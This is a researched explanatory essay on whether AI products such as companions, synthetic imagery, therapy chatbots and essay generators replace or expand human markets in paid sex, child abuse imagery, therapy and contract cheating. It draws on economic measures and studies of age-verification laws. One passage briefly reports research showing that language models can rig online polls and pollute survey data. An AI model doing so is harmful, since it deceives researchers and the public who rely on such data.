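# Do AI Substitutes Shrink Harmful Human Markets or Expand Them?

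## What does it mean for an AI product to replace a harmful market?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, speech or video on request. Since about 2022, companies and hobbyists have used it to build products that imitate what people once got only from other people. AI companions are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or sexual conversation. Image generators make pornography without performers, and some people use them to make sexual pictures of children. Therapy chatbots hold conversations modelled on psychotherapy.

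Some supporters defend these products by pointing to what they might replace. If the human version of an activity injures people, or too few humans provide it, a machine version could be an improvement even if nobody would call it good in itself. This defence assumes that the machine version replaces the human one, but a new product may instead leave the old market unchanged or bring it new customers.

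### The claims

The claim about prostitution is the oldest. David Levy, author of *Love and Sex with Robots*, told Scientific American that people's reasons for paying for sex, such as variety or freedom from commitment, "could also apply to sex with robots" (Choi, *Humans Marrying Robots?*). *Robots, men and sex tourism* (Yeoman and Mars, 2012) went further, calling robot sex "a solution to a host of problems", chiefly sexually transmitted infection and human trafficking. In *Sex Work, Technological Unemployment and the Basic Income Guarantee*, the legal scholar Danaher (2014) called the prediction that robots will replace human prostitutes the displacement hypothesis, and compared it with a rival prediction that human prostitution will remain competitive. InsideHook's *How Will AI Porn Affect Real, Human Sex Lives?* mentions a similar argument about pornography, that AI versions could reduce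 harm to women in the industry.

Another claim concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video of child sexual abuse. Synthetic CSAM is made or altered with generative AI, and includes altered pictures of real children. The argument that it could replace other CSAM is older than generative AI. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made images of this kind. The majority reasoned that if virtual images were identical to illegal ones, the illegal ones would be "driven from the market by the indistinguishable substitutes" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). The justices thought few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would do.

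The popular version of the argument is about people who view abuse imagery. In The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime*, a researcher who studies synthetic abuse imagery quoted comments posted under a BBC interview. One commenter hoped the technology would keep offenders "away from actual children". The researcher calls this idea the substitute hypothesis and argues against it. Fortune reported that some people see such images as a less harmful outlet for paedophiles, while experts warn of danger to minors.

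These two arguments are separate, though people often conflate them. The justices were discussing a producer's motive, while the commenters were discussing what a viewer does next. The commenters' idea is an instance of the outlet hypothesis, also called catharsis, which claims that a harmless or less harmful release reduces harmful acts. Synthetic images could ruin the trade in recordings without affecting a man who abuses a child at home and never sells a picture. They could also calm some viewers while the trade continued.

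The claim about therapy starts from a shortage of providers. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth professor whose laboratory built the Therabot chatbot, says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that there is "no replacement for in-person care", but that far too few people can give it. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Even the best-supplied American settings have only about 35 providers per 100,000 people, according to his research centre, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Roughly one person in three has a mental health disorder in a given year, which leaves more than 900 people to each provider. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the commercial case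 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. He said that everyone should probably have a therapist and that he thinks people without one "will have an AI", which he expects to add to their friendships.

The advocates of therapy chatbots make a different promise from the rest. They want chatbots to increase the total amount of therapy without taking clients away from anyone.

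### The vocabulary

A substitute is a product whose availability lowers demand for another product. When a supermarket starts stocking its own cheap cola, for example, it sells less of the famous brand. A complement raises demand for another product, as cheap printers do for ink. The products alone don't determine which they are. A recorded song may lead one listener to skip a concert and another to buy a ticket, so whether recordings are a substitute or a complement for concerts across the whole market depends on how many listeners of each kind there are and how much they spend.

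Displacement here means that the arrival of the AI product causes the human activity to decline. If a translator loses menu work because restaurants now use a translation program, that loss is displacement. But if half the restaurants in town also closed that year, the work lost to those closures should not count.

Anyone who says a market has expanded needs to specify which activity increased. Digital cameras destroyed most of the film-developing trade, but people took far more photographs with them, and later with phones, than they had on film. Photography as a whole expanded while one part done by people shrank. In other cases the part done by people also grows, which makes the new product a complement to it.

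Two more terms describe slower processes by which a mild product might increase demand for a harmful one. Normalization is a change in beliefs or norms that makes a harmful activity seem more acceptable, as when everyone on a road drives ten over the limit and people stop thinking of it as speeding. A gateway effect occurs when using a milder product causes later use of a more harmful one, as when a teenager develops a taste for alcohol from sweet canned cocktails and moves on to vodka. Normalization can affect people who never use the product, while a gateway effect is limited to its users. People can easily mistake selection, a difference that existed before any use, for a gateway effect, because the kind of teenager who buys canned cocktails might have ended up drinking vodka anyway.

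All of these can operate in one market at once, probably at different speeds. Customers respond quickly to price and convenience, while norms may take years to change. An early study could therefore find real substitution but miss a normalization effect that later outweighs it.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

Someone who says an AI product will replace a harmful trade may mean that fewer people will buy from humans, that there will be fewer human providers, that less of the activity will happen in total, or that there will be less harm. The table defines each of these for the three markets.

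| Outcome | Paid sex | Recorded child abuse | Therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer buyers | Fewer clients pay a person | Fewer people seek recordings of real children | Fewer patients see a human therapist |
| Fewer human providers | Fewer people sell sex | Fewer people record abuse | Fewer therapists practise |
| Less total activity | Less paid sexual service, human and machine together | Fewer images in circulation, real and synthetic together | Less therapy of any kind |
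| Less harm | Less coercion, violence and disease; some would add less buying of sex as such | Fewer children abused, and fewer people viewing each recording | Fewer people untreated or badly treated |

In Yeoman and Mars's scenario for Amsterdam in 2050, the number of human sex workers falls while the sex trade as a whole thrives, though they don't remark on the difference. The city council has licensed a club staffed by about a hundred androids, with entry at 10,000 euros. Human sex workers cannot compete on price or quality, and many close the windows from which they work. But the council licensed the club to keep sex tourism alive, including stag parties and convention visitors, and clients feel no guilt because they have not had sex with a person.

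Trafficking also disappears in the same scenario, which requires the separate assumption that traffickers give up when their clients leave. Even if local demand falls, they might instead cut prices or move their victims to a city without androids.

Human providers can also stay in business and sell AI products themselves, so this market is not simply AI competing with human workers. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) describes a performer on the subscription site OnlyFans who now offers an AI version of herself for personalised sexual chats, photos, videos and live calls. The twin adds to what Phillips sells, but it may compete with other performers, since it can talk to any number of fans at once and some of those fans may have been paying someone else. A single launch cannot show whether that is happening.

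Danaher thinks the number of human providers could rise even as clients switch to machines, because people who lose other jobs to automation may turn to selling sex.

Harm is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. If the clients who leave for AI companions are mostly the lonely and considerate ones, the women still in the trade will have fewer clients to choose from, and some may accept men or acts they would once have refused. Sales would fall, but the remaining sales would be more dangerous on average. Whether total harm rose or fell would depend on the size of the two changes, and sales figures measure only the first. This may not be the usual pattern, but a fall in buyers does not rule it out.

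### Why the three cases need different tests

People disagree about what makes paid sex harmful. Few would dispute the harm when a trafficker holds someone by force. Beyond such cases, one view is that the purchase itself is harmful, so every sale a machine prevents is a gain, whatever the conditions. People who hold this view do not necessarily welcome the machines. In *The threat ‘porn tech’ poses to our shared humanity*, Esther (2026), a survivor of prostitution and pornography and policy adviser to the campaign group Nordic Model Now!, includes sex robots and AI girlfriends in that threat. If such products teach buyers to regard women as things to order, prostitution could fall while that attitude becomes more normal elsewhere.

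The opposing view treats sex work as work and attributes the harm to conditions such as criminal law, stigma, violence, poverty and weak legal protection. Danaher takes no side on the ethics, but he notes that sex workers are typically self-employed, even in brothels owned by others, and lack the rights of other workers, including where the trade is legal. Economic desperation drives many of them into it. If a machine took their clients, they would lose their income and have little else, and since many keep their work secret, a government would struggle to find and help them. Two observers could agree that the number of women selling sex had fallen by, say, ten per cent, and still disagree about whether those women had escaped or lost their jobs. Better data would narrow that disagreement only by establishing what the women did next.

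Recorded child abuse allows no such dispute, because a child cannot consent and the recording documents a crime. The 2002 opinion restates two reasons the Supreme Court had given earlier for banning such recordings outright. The trade provides a financial motive for abuse, and each new circulation of a recording injures the child again. Even if every producer stopped tomorrow, existing copies would go on doing damage for as long as people shared them, so an AI product that replaced this market would have to reduce the circulation of existing recordings as well as the production of new ones.

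Synthetic images can also do harm themselves. An offender can make them from a photograph of a real child and use them to target that child. The researcher in The Critic also found that users in the online communities where these images appear treated them as "an exciting supplement" to real recordings, which makes them a complement in the terms above, and that commenters often offered to trade the real thing. This evidence comes from an avowed opponent watching public comment sections, where people who had quietly switched to synthetic images would have little reason to post. Still, it is based on observation, unlike the commenters' hopeful guess.

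Unlike a harmful market, therapy usually helps people, though some of it is poor, so there is reason to fear AI displacing it. Whether a chatbot benefits a given user depends on the care that person would otherwise have had. For someone on a waiting list with nowhere to turn at two in the morning, a chatbot that works at all is a gain. Therabot's first trial is relevant to such users. Jacobson's team gave 106 people the app for four weeks and compared them with 104 who had no access to it, and the users' symptoms improved significantly. The trial did not compare the app with a therapist, and the researchers warn that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without a clinician's oversight.

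The same app may be a step down for someone who already has a therapist or would have got one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* warns that disadvantaged groups could get only the software while better-off patients keep human care, and that AI tools could displace in-person services in rural and poor areas. Older people, people on low incomes and ethnic minorities also tend to trust and use digital tools less. Suppose a rural clinic closes because its funder decides that an app now covers the district. If the app has more users than the clinic had patients, total use of mental health care will rise in the figures even though the district has lost its clinic.

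## How can replacement be told apart from expansion?

In the district that lost its clinic, the rising total included both patients who moved from the clinic to the app and people who had previously used neither. Economists have good tools for measuring how customers move between products, because competition regulators need them to judge whether two merging companies are rivals. Those tools need an addition to account for people who were not already customers of any company.

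### Elasticity and diversion

Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in sales of one product when the price of another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI companion app raises its price by 10 per cent and 200 of its 1,000 subscribers cancel. Over the same weeks, human performers who sell paid chat go from 600 customers to 630, and nothing else changes. Let H be the performers' customers, A the app's subscribers, P the app's price, and Δ the change in each. Then:

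cross-price elasticity = (ΔH ÷ H) ÷ (ΔP ÷ P) = 5% ÷ 10% = 0.5

A positive number means that the two products are substitutes, and a negative number means that they are complements. The diversion ratio uses the same events but counts people. It is the share of those leaving one product who go to one particular alternative:

diversion ratio = ΔH ÷ (−ΔA) = 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15

So 15 of every 100 people who left the app went to a human performer. The other 85 went to a different app or gave up paid chat, which economists call choosing the outside good.

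Cross-price elasticity and the diversion ratio can rank alternatives differently. In *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2021) give the example of one product with a cross-price elasticity of 0.03 and 10 per cent of the market, and another with an elasticity of 0.01 and 35 per cent. More people switch to the second product because its smaller percentage gain applies to a much larger customer base. The diversion ratio is usually the better measure of replacement, since the number of people who switch matters more.

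Researchers can also estimate a diversion ratio where nobody pays. Many chatbots are free, and people who collect abuse images often swap them. Conlon and Mortimer show that researchers can use a change in quality, distance or availability instead of a change in price, provided that the change makes the product less attractive and leaves the alternatives unchanged.

The measured rate of substitution also depends on the size of the change, though. A small price rise drives out the customers who cared least about the product, while removing the product drives out everyone, including the most loyal. Using data on car sales, Conlon and Mortimer found that asking what buyers would choose if their model were unavailable understated the share who would buy no car by around 30 per cent, compared with a small price change. If an AI companion company closes and a tenth of its users turn to paid sex,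 that figure may not apply to users who leave over a one-dollar rise in the subscription price.

The theory has a more serious limit for these markets. Conlon and Mortimer assume that each person picks exactly one option, so a person who leaves one product can only add to the sales of another. That is reasonable for cars, but it doesn't fit a man who uses an AI companion and also pays for sex, or one who starts paying for sex because the companion gave him the idea. Because the model rules out complements, testing for them requires a different model.

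### A net-change account

A simple account adds up every way in which the AI product changes purchases from humans:

net fall in purchases = purchases dropped by existing buyers − purchases begun by newcomers + purchases removed by sellers' responses

Existing buyers bought from humans before the AI product arrived. Newcomers had not, and start buying from humans because of it. The sellers' term can be positive or negative. Some sellers may quit when clients leave, which removes purchases and raises the term, while others may cut prices or advertise more, which adds purchases and lowers it. The term can also be negative if the AI product enlarges the whole trade and sellers expand with it. This scale effect also appears in arguments about legal prostitution and trafficking.

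In an invented example, an AI product has 1,000,000 users, 50,000 of whom already buy from humans ten times a year each. After adopting the product, they each buy eight times a year, which removes 100,000 purchases a year. The other 950,000 users have never bought from humans. If 1 per cent of them start, at ten purchases a year each, they add 95,000. Assuming sellers do not change their behaviour, the product reduces the trade by only 5,000 purchases a year, even though every existing buyer cuts back by a fifth.

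| Share of non-buyers who start | Purchases begun | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47,500 | 52,500 fewer |
| 1% | 95,000 | 5,000 fewer |
| 1.05% | about 100,000 | about none |
| 2% | 190,000 | 90,000 more |

Total purchases rise if more than about 1.05 per cent of non-buyers start buying. This threshold is the 100,000 purchases dropped divided by the 9,500,000 that would begin if every non-buyer started. It is low because non-buyers outnumber buyers by nineteen to one. Even if all 50,000 buyers gave up completely, it would rise only to 5.3 per cent. The rarer the harmful activity is among users, the fewer new buyers it takes to cancel the benefit. If just 1 per cent of the product's users were existing buyers, each still dropping two purchases, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent.

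Purchases may differ in how much harm they do, so each term needs a weight for harm per purchase. If newcomers' purchases do half as much harm as the ones existing buyers drop, the product can recruit about 2.1 per cent of non-buyers before total harm rises. The purchases that continue also need a weight. In the example, existing buyers still make 400,000 purchases a year. If the gentler clients leave and the average remaining purchase becomes 25 per cent more harmful, the added harm cancels the gain from the 100,000 dropped purchases, even with no newcomers.

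### Why surveys struggle with an entry rate of one per cent

A survey would have to be very large to measure the entry rate precisely enough to tell replacement from expansion. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a survey of 1,000 non-buyers could give a rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent by chance alone, a range consistent with both a large fall and a large rise in purchases. Measuring the rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 respondents.

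A bigger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct wrong answers, and when an activity is rare, most wrong answers inflate the estimate. Marginal Revolution's *Defensive Gun Use and the Difficult Statistics of Rare Events* (2018) discusses surveys in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 12,870 people whether they had used a gun in self-defence. Only 117 said yes, while 12,656 said no. Because there are so many more noes, a slip or a joke is far more likely to turn a no into a yes than the reverse.

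Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, found the source of such an error in other researchers' estimate of how many non-citizens vote, which was based on a large US election survey. Among people who answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012, 99.9 per cent of those who called themselves citizens in 2010 did so again. But citizens made up almost the whole sample, so the remaining 0.1 per cent came to 20 people, compared with only 85 who called themselves non-citizens both times. Three of the 20 had voted in 2010, and none of the 85 had. The supposed non-citizen voters were almost certainly citizens who had ticked the wrong box.

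In the invented example, an error of that kind is enough to reverse the conclusion. If the true entry rate is 0.6 per cent, the AI product reduces purchases by a net 43,000 a year. A survey of 10,000 non-buyers would contain 60 genuine newcomers. If half a per cent of the rest falsely answered yes, about 50 more people would be wrongly counted as newcomers, and the measured rate would be 1.1 per cent, which implies a small rise in purchases.

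Shame causes the opposite error, underreporting. In the gun surveys, 86 people refused to answer, nearly as many as said yes, and people have much stronger reasons to refuse or lie when asked about buying sex or looking at abuse images. Researchers can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

AI-generated responses now add error to online surveys. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes research showing that language models can rig online opinion polls, though they may not be doing so often yet. In a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human probably had not written, but around 16 per cent did at a thirteenth company. The survey company Prolific built the detection tool and paid for the study. A contamination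 rate just under 1 per cent would hardly matter for most questions, but here it is about the size of the effect in dispute.

### What goes wrong with each design

A randomised trial deals best with selection, because chance decides who gets the product. A good example comes from a competition case about free apps, in which the US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for monopolisation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the suit on 18 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025). In its opinion (2025), the court gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta.

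List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. He paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while the rest got a fixed weekly payment. The paid group cut that time by about two-thirds. Leaving aside web browsers, YouTube gained the largest share of the freed time, but people spend a lot of time on YouTube anyway. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by the share of time the same person had previously spent on it. A ratio of 1 means that people spread their freed time in the same proportions as before, so the apps with higher ratios are the real substitutes. For people leaving Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat, and not much above 1 for anything else.

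The same method would work for an AI companion and a lawful alternative, such as paid chat with a performer, but it would be much worse at detecting new buyers. If List had given the companion to half of his 6,000 people, and the proportions of the invented example held, he would expect fewer than 30 new buyers. Among the 106 people who used the Therabot app in its trial, he would expect one. In most countries, researchers could not lawfully hand out synthetic abuse imagery at random. And if the product changes norms across a whole society, the control group's attitudes shift too, so comparing the groups would miss that effect.

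Natural experiments avoid some of these problems because a law or an accident assigns people to conditions, often millions at once. After India banned TikTok in 2020, List used a method called synthetic control to compare India with a weighted average of other countries that had matched its earlier usage. Indians were spending over 20 per cent more time on Facebook two weeks after the ban and over 60 per cent more after nine months, while Facebook use in the comparison countries had not changed.

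So an early measurement would have found about a third of the eventual effect. But waiting makes the ban's effect harder to isolate, because other events pile up. The comparison countries also went through the pandemic, but List's method would attribute to the ban any shock that hit only India. Very short events show what people do with an idle hour, but not what habits they would form. For example, when YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018, time on Facebook rose by 7 per cent.

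Panel data follow the same people over time without an experiment. Meta had recorded the app use of almost 50,000 people for eighteen weeks, and List looked at which apps gained when someone's Facebook time fell. The court found this evidence persuasive but conceded that other changes in people's lives might have affected the results. Selection is the main worry. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok had reduced the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 per cent, and by 17 to 26 per cent among those who had installed TikTok. Part of that gap could be because people already bored with Facebook were quicker to install TikTok. Similarly, if someone signs up for an AI girlfriend after a divorce and then starts or stops visiting sex workers, the divorce may be the reason.

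User surveys measure stated intentions rather than behaviour. The UK's competition regulator uses them in retail mergers, asking shoppers where they would go if their store closed, because too few would leave over a price rise to give a reliable estimate. Shoppers know the other supermarkets and have no reason to lie. A man asked whether he would visit prostitutes if he didn't have his AI companion has to guess, and if he likes the product he has a motive to say yes. A survey of current users also misses people who have stopped using the app. Some of them may have dropped it after it led them to buy from humans, and leaving them out would hide evidence of expansion.

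### Why market totals mislead

Market totals are meant to count everyone, but in hidden markets they include only what somebody reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected CSAM from US technology companies. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these reports measured the market, they would show very rapid growth in synthetic abuse imagery.

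Amazon made about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and had reported everything its software matched to known abuse material. After human review, Amazon retracted 99.60 per cent of these reports as false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces months of confusion to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for generative AI that companies ticked for different reasons. When NCMEC disclosed 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, the New York Times described a flood of AI-made images. But Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports and says none of them concerned AI-generated material.

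Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, still roughly six times the 2024 figure. Some of that increase may be real. But NCMEC counts only a little over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing synthetic CSAM, and more than 133,000 contain too little information to show what part AI played. The companies' labels are also unreliable. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000. Anyone using those labels to compare synthetic with recorded material would count most of the synthetic files as recorded.

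Totals also reflect other changes that happen at the same time. The first US state law requiring pornography sites to check ages took effect in Louisiana on 1 January 2023, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years, more states passed such laws while AI image generators and companions spread. Someone looking only at traffic to Pornhub, the largest pornography site, could mistakenly attribute its losses to AI pornography. Researchers who studied the laws directly explained those losses much better.

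### What happened when Pornhub closed its doors

Twenty-five US states have passed age-verification laws for pornography sites since 2023. Pornhub responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of these states. Two large rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. A person in a blocked state could give up, switch to a rival, or keep using Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer seem to be somewhere else.

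Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, measured how much of each happened. Their data came from Comscore, a company that compensates people, typically with free software, for letting it record their browsing. The panel covered about 555,000 adults' computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. Comscore knows where its panel members live, so a Texan who used a VPN to appear in California still counted as a Texan.

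The researchers compared each state's browsing before and after Pornhub's exit with browsing in states where Pornhub was still open:

effect = (change in blocked states) − (change in open states over the same weeks)

This is a difference-in-differences design. If a national trend such as the growth of AI pornography affects all states equally, the subtraction removes it. The exits came on different dates in different states, so some other event is unlikely to explain the changes after all of them. In the sixteen weeks before an exit, Pornhub use in the two groups of states followed nearly the same path.

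In the second month after an exit, time on Pornhub was 54 per cent lower, while XVideos and XNXX gained. The researchers also worked out what happened to total time on the 25 biggest adult sites, where the average device had spent 4.68 minutes a week.

| What became of the time | Minutes per device per week | Of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | about 50 |
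| Stayed on restricted sites, through VPNs | 1.41 | about 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | about 10 |
| Left the top adult sites | 0.49 | about 10 |

The restricted sites lost 0.98 minutes, of which 0.49 went to unrestricted sites, so the diversion ratio is one half. The other half went to the outside good. But only about a fifth of all the time people had spent on the restricted sites moved to rivals, because most users got round the block.

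The VPN figure is an inference, because Comscore does not record whether panel members use VPNs. The researchers attributed the time still spent on restricted sites to VPNs, but some of it could be people landing on Pornhub's notice that it had closed. That seems a minor problem, since such visits should have dwindled as people learned about the block, making the effect grow over time, and it did not grow that way.

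Total time on adult sites, including more than 200,000 small ones, fell by about 8 per cent, with no sign that people moved to obscure sites. Use of TikTok and Reddit, which carry some sexual content, seemed to rise, but the estimates were imprecise, and the changes on those two sites and Twitter/X together made up less than half of the lost time. Total time fell by about 0.2 minutes per device in the first month and 0.5 in the second. The study stops after about two months, so it cannot show whether people eventually went back.

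The results for young people conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would bypass the block too. But on desktop computers, time spent fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests that some children stopped.

Comscore does not record private browsing, and 87 per cent of the devices were desktop computers, although people mostly watch pornography on phones. The researchers argue that private browsing does not get around a block and that they saw no shift towards other privacy tools, so these gaps should limit how widely the figures apply more than they weaken the evidence that the laws caused the change. The data also exclude OnlyFans, so they cannot show how the laws affected performers' incomes. They do not separate any AI image generators from the other small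 sites.

### The same laws in search data

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied the same laws using Google Trends, which reports how often people search for a term relative to its own peak. They publicly registered their hypotheses before the main analysis, which made it harder to report only favorable results, though they later dropped some search terms and one planned test. They combined data from states without the laws into a statistical comparison for the states with them, and compared the two over three months.

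Searches for Pornhub fell by 51 per cent and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 per cent. Searches for "VPN" rose by 23.6 per cent and for "porn" by 4.3 per cent. The team reran the analysis about 800 ways for each term, changing the start date, the statistical method and the group of states. The effect went in the predicted direction in at least 98 per cent of the runs for every term except "VPN", where the figure was 81 per cent. All the runs that didn't match the prediction dated the effect from the day a law passed, before the sites had changed anything.

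Searches for Pornhub fell by about the same percentage as searches for XVideos rose, but Pornhub started with about three times as many. For every 300 earlier searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, about 153 Pornhub searches disappeared and 48 XVideos searches appeared. The diversion ratio is therefore about 0.31, well below the half found in the browsing data. Some difference is expected. Google works out location from the internet address, so a Texan on a VPN drops out of the Texas figures and looks like someone who stopped. Lang and colleagues also counted only one rival site, and they measured searches rather than minutes of viewing.

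The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), concludes that overall consumption probably fell. The documentation for the statistics package mlsynth, *Generalized synthetic control*, reports a rerun of the main analysis that closely reproduced three of the four estimates and came within a point of the fourth on a 100-point scale, but its summary is that the laws "redirected traffic without reducing it". Google Trends points can't be compared directly across search terms, because each term has its own scale. Pornhub lost 34 points and XVideos gained 28, but a point of Pornhub searches represents far more people than a point of XVideos searches. Converting the points to a common unit shows a clear fall, and Brown and colleagues, who measured minutes directly, also found a fall.

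## Did ChatGPT destroy the trade in ghostwritten essays?

Contract cheating is the clearest case so far of AI displacing an illicit human trade, although the amount of cheating has probably not fallen. In contract cheating, a student enlists a third party to do an assessment. According to *Accused* (2023), the student typically buys custom-made work from a company, or "essay mill". When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these students gained a nearly free machine alternative.

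### The trade before 2022

A student chose a subject, grade, page count and deadline on an essay mill's website, then paid by card. KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'*, a 2025 interview with the Oxford sociologist Patricia Kingori and the film-maker Eloise King, puts the price at about $8 a page, and more for subjects like engineering or medicine. The deadline could be as short as six hours. Some customers were wealthy enough to buy every assignment until graduation, but most did the bulk of their own work and hired a writer as a last resort.

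The writers were very often students or graduates in Kenya, which has good English-language schooling and too few jobs for the people who finish it. BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat*, from 2021, describes how they got orders through the essay mills' websites. Writers needed an account on one of these sites, and accounts with good reviews sold for as much as 500,000 shillings, about $4,550. Most profile pictures on the sites showed white faces and tended to be fake. Account owners passed orders down to juniors. David, a final-year student, earned 250 shillings ($2.28) a page and had written around 360 essays in two years. Kennedy, a former teacher who ran a team, made about $1,360 a month, slightly more than the average wage.

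Nobody knows how big the trade was. Thomas Lancaster, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who studies contract cheating, put it at more than $1 billion worldwide in a report by The World (2020). King puts it at $15 billion, with about 40,000 writers in Nairobi alone. If those writers each earned $1,000 a month and kept 30 per cent of the fee, which is King's estimate of their share, students paid about $1.6 billion a year for work from Nairobi. That is more than Lancaster's minimum for the whole world, but for King's total to be right, the rest of the world would have to sell more than eight times as much as Nairobi. Many writers worked part-time for far less than $1,000, so the true figure for the city may be much lower.

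Estimates of how many students bought essays are no more certain. The most quoted come from a 2018 review by Newton, which pooled 65 studies with 54,514 respondents. On average 3.52 per cent of students admitted to contract cheating, but in studies since 2014 the figure was 15.7 per cent. Differing definitions may explain part of the increase. *International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education* lists other surveys with rates of 3.5, 5.78 and 7.4 per cent, and the last rises to 16.9 per cent if it includes unpaid help from friends and family. *Meaningful crime prevention or just an 'Act'* cites Australian data that suggest a decline, to 2.8 per cent in 2014. All these figures are probably too low because some students are ashamed to admit cheating.

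### The fall in Kenya

Some ghostwriters were getting less work within months of ChatGPT's release. In spring 2023 a 27-year-old named Collins told Rest of World that he was getting 30 to 40-odd assignments a month, down from 50 to 70 a year earlier, and that his monthly income had dropped from $900–1,200 to $500–800. Wade Brian, a finance student who had done up to 60 assignments a month in 2022, got barely ten in March 2023.

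The decline was uneven at first. Langat, a mathematics graduate, said in Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2023) that his income fell sharply at the start of the year, then picked up as lecturers learned to spot machine-written essays. Harold, an American customer who had spent $1,100 on four essays in two years, tried ChatGPT but went back to hiring writers in Africa after having an essay returned.

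That recovery didn't last. In People Daily's *Kenya's academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs*, a Nairobi writer with six years in the trade said that work had become very hard to find without long-standing clients. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* cites a 2026 New York Times report that the industry had shrunk to almost nothing from its peak of at least 40,000 people in Nairobi. Teresios Bundi, who appears in the Times feature, wrote more than 2,500 essays over twelve years and ran a business that hired students and charged $40 to $70 a paper. He now works for a German government development organisation.

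Reporters writing about lost work will find people who have lost it, and there is no official count to check their accounts against. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, noted in 2023 that the ICT ministry's estimate of 500,000 young people working online has no breakdown for academic writing. The most visible figure, the membership of a Facebook group for writers that King followed, roughly tripled from about 60,000 between 2020 and 2023, even though incomes were already falling by then. People join such groups to look for work, so membership can rise when work is scarce.

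### Orders, clicks and traffic

Order counts would be better evidence, but essay mills have little reason to publish them. One set is available second-hand, through the advertising company PropellerAds. Lejme, a search-marketing agency, ran a website that attracted students searching for essays and sent them to firms that sold papers. The site had 418,441 clicks and 2,035 orders in 2022, and 402,723 clicks and 287 orders in 2023.

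Clicks fell by 4 per cent and orders by 86 per cent. In 2022 it took about 206 clicks to produce an order, and a year later about 1,400. Students were still searching for essay help and reaching the page, but far fewer of them placed orders. These figures come from a single site, and higher prices at the partner firms could explain some of the drop, but they seem unlikely to explain a fall this large.

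If the same happened at other sites, web traffic will badly understate the fall in sales. In *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues found that visits from unpaid search results to 44 Spanish sites surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023. Remote assessment had probably driven the surge, so its end could explain part of the decline. A conference abstract on 63 Spanish sites, *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), reports strong growth between 2021 and 2023 and mentions no fall. The two findings are compatible if traffic peaked in 2023, but neither is strong evidence about what students bought.

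Sociologist Mark Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* cites data compiled by Joseph Thibault showing that essay-mill traffic has dropped significantly but not disappeared, while traffic to AI services that sell writing help to students has jumped. Michael Veale, a specialist in digital regulation, described "a huge array of AI essay mill adverts" on TikTok and Meta's platforms in Times Higher Education's *AI writing services proliferating despite essay mill bans*. Some of the money has evidently moved to new sellers. The law is another possible explanation in England, where selling these services became a crime only months before ChatGPT came out, but Carrigan notes that prosecutors had no record of an offence reaching even a first hearing.

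Chegg, a homework-help company, is poor evidence on this question, though it is often cited. Its shares lost nearly half their value in May 2023 after it disclosed that ChatGPT was hurting its business, according to Plagiarism Today's *What is Next for Essay Mills?* (2023). But Search Engine Journal reports that Chegg's traffic was already declining before ChatGPT launched, and that searches for the brand had been shrinking since 2020.

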